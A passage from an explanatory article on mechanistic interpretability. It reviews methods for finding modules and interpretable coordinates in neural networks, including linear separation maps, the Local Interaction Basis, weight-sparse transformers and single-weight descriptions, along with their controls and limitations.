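In a second experiment, ten tanh networks had to report either the motion or the color of a stimulus, depending on the context. Neither single neurons nor rotations separated the two decisions, whether the blocks had 2 dimensions or 50. A general linear map with 15 dimensions per block scored 0.28. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and accuracy on color by less than 4%.

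A linear map with so much freedom might create a separation that isn't in the network. Saha and colleagues checked for this with several controls. For each of the ten networks, they tried 100 random maps that stretched the activity exactly as much as the trained map did. The random maps scored 0.001 on average, compared with 0.26 for the trained maps. Maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The method also failed, as it should, on pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, scoring at most 0.05.

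These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone explains the scores, but they don't show that training created the separation. Motion and color enter the network as separate inputs, and even random connections might keep them in separable directions. Training only the output layer of a network with random recurrent weights could test this.

### Finding information is not the same as finding a module

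Saha and colleagues also looked for separate content and style in image models, and separate meaning and sentence structure in language models. They tested these coordinates by retrieval rather than by switching anything off. For each image, they found the 99 nearest images in the style coordinates and counted how many shared its style, then repeated this in the content coordinates.

With a general linear map, an image's neighbors in the style coordinates of Swin-Base, an image transformer, were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbors in the content coordinates. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and only 1.1 when each neuron had to belong to either the style or the content coordinates. Language models showed a similar pattern. ResNets were an exception among the image models, because no set of coordinates retrieved style well.

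When the researchers shuffled the content and style labels, the separation disappeared, so the models do contain this information in separable form. This does not show that the models use it separately. In the motion and color networks, a single direction accounted for 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion signal, yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues suggest testing whether removing the content coordinates impairs object recognition but not judgments of texture.

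The researchers have to choose the functions first, as with the masks of Csordás and colleagues but not with blind partitioning. They can confirm that a suspected pair is separable, but they can't list the modules of an unfamiliar network.

An ordinary clustering algorithm would also fail to find the tanh network's modules even if someone supplied the right coordinates. Tanh acts on each neuron separately, so after a rotation the effect of one coordinate on another depends on the values of all the others. The new coordinates therefore have no fixed table of weights between them, and a researcher has to measure their interactions on data to draw a graph of them.

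### The Local Interaction Basis

An earlier project did build such a graph and partition it. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, looked for coordinates that interact as little as possible, without specifying any functions in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. In each layer, find the directions in which activity varies over a dataset, drop those that hardly vary, and rescale the rest to vary equally.
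2. Starting from the last layer and working backward, measure how small changes in each direction affect the next layer. Rotate the coordinates to line up with the strongest effects, and drop directions that have none.
3. Draw an edge between coordinates in adjacent layers, with a strength based on how much one contributes to the other across the dataset.
4. Maximize Q with the Leiden algorithm, a successor to the Louvain method.

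Before the last step, the researchers replaced each strength with its logarithm, as Radicchi and colleagues later suggested for weighted graphs in general.

The best test was a set of five small transformers that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. Such networks represent numbers as waves of several frequencies. The computations for different frequencies should hardly interact, so each frequency should form its own module. In one network, the communities mostly separated the three most important frequencies. But the researchers had picked this network as the simplest of the five and adjusted the resolution setting for it. The communities in the other networks were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the partitioning did not work reliably.

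The new coordinates isolated some useful directions. In small perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, a single direction in each layer distinguished animals from vehicles. When the researchers set the value along this direction to the average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. With only 25 edges between each pair of layers, the network stayed within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy.

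On GPT-2 small and a much smaller language model, the method found no evidence of modules. Apart from a few coordinates that tracked position in the text, the features were hard to interpret, and their interactions remained dense. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect they were wrong to assume that a language model has no more features than dimensions. If it has more, no rotation can give each feature its own coordinate. Their negative result is therefore evidence against modules in these coordinates, but weaker evidence against modules in a larger set of features.

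### Training the neurons to be better nodes

Another option is to train a network so that its neurons are good coordinates. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most weights to be exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually lowered the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

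Limiting the number of nonzero weights discourages rotations. The two-channel network needs four nonzero weights in its original form but eight after the rotation, so a network limited to four has to keep the channels apart. An L1 penalty has a similar but milder effect, since the absolute weights add up to 4 before the rotation and 5.66 after it. An L2 penalty favors neither version. None of these constraints determines the scale of each neuron, but rescaling leaves the pattern of zeros unchanged.

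The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes, that could do the task with every other node frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One of its neurons detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

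A circuit like this has an identifiable function, but it isn't necessarily a cluster. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Six channels in another circuit, which counts nested brackets, have 283 edges. If the unused edges are about as strong as the others, most of these components' connection weight leads outside their circuits, and a partitioning algorithm would be unlikely to group them together. It might find larger clusters in which several circuits share parts.

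Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The Transformer Circuits Thread note cites a replication by Drori, who found that circuits in weight-sparse models can be easy to interpret but unfaithful to the full model's computation.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks by examining one weight at a time. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to recognize such places. For one weight, the program checks whether the current word is "import" or "from". A weight passed the test if keeping it only in the places its program selected recovered at least 75% of its effect, and keeping it only in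 the other places recovered at most 25%. The program also couldn't select more than half of the text.

| Model | Weights that pass on one new text | Weights that pass reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The abstract reports that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description, but the stricter test in the last column gives lower figures. The rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the programs, although sparse models always had higher rates. A description covers when a weight matters but not what it computes.

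Of these attempts to find better coordinates, only the Local Interaction Basis included community detection. Gao and colleagues found circuits by starting from tasks, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim described weights individually. A weight-sparse transformer would still be a good candidate for partitioning, because its graph is sparse like a netlist and its neurons are less arbitrary as nodes than those of an ordinary model. OpenAI has also released the weights, along with the circuits for the tasks. Researchers could partition the graph and compare its score with the scores of copies rewired within each matrix so that every node keeps the same number of edges. They could then check whether the weights inside a community have similar descriptions.
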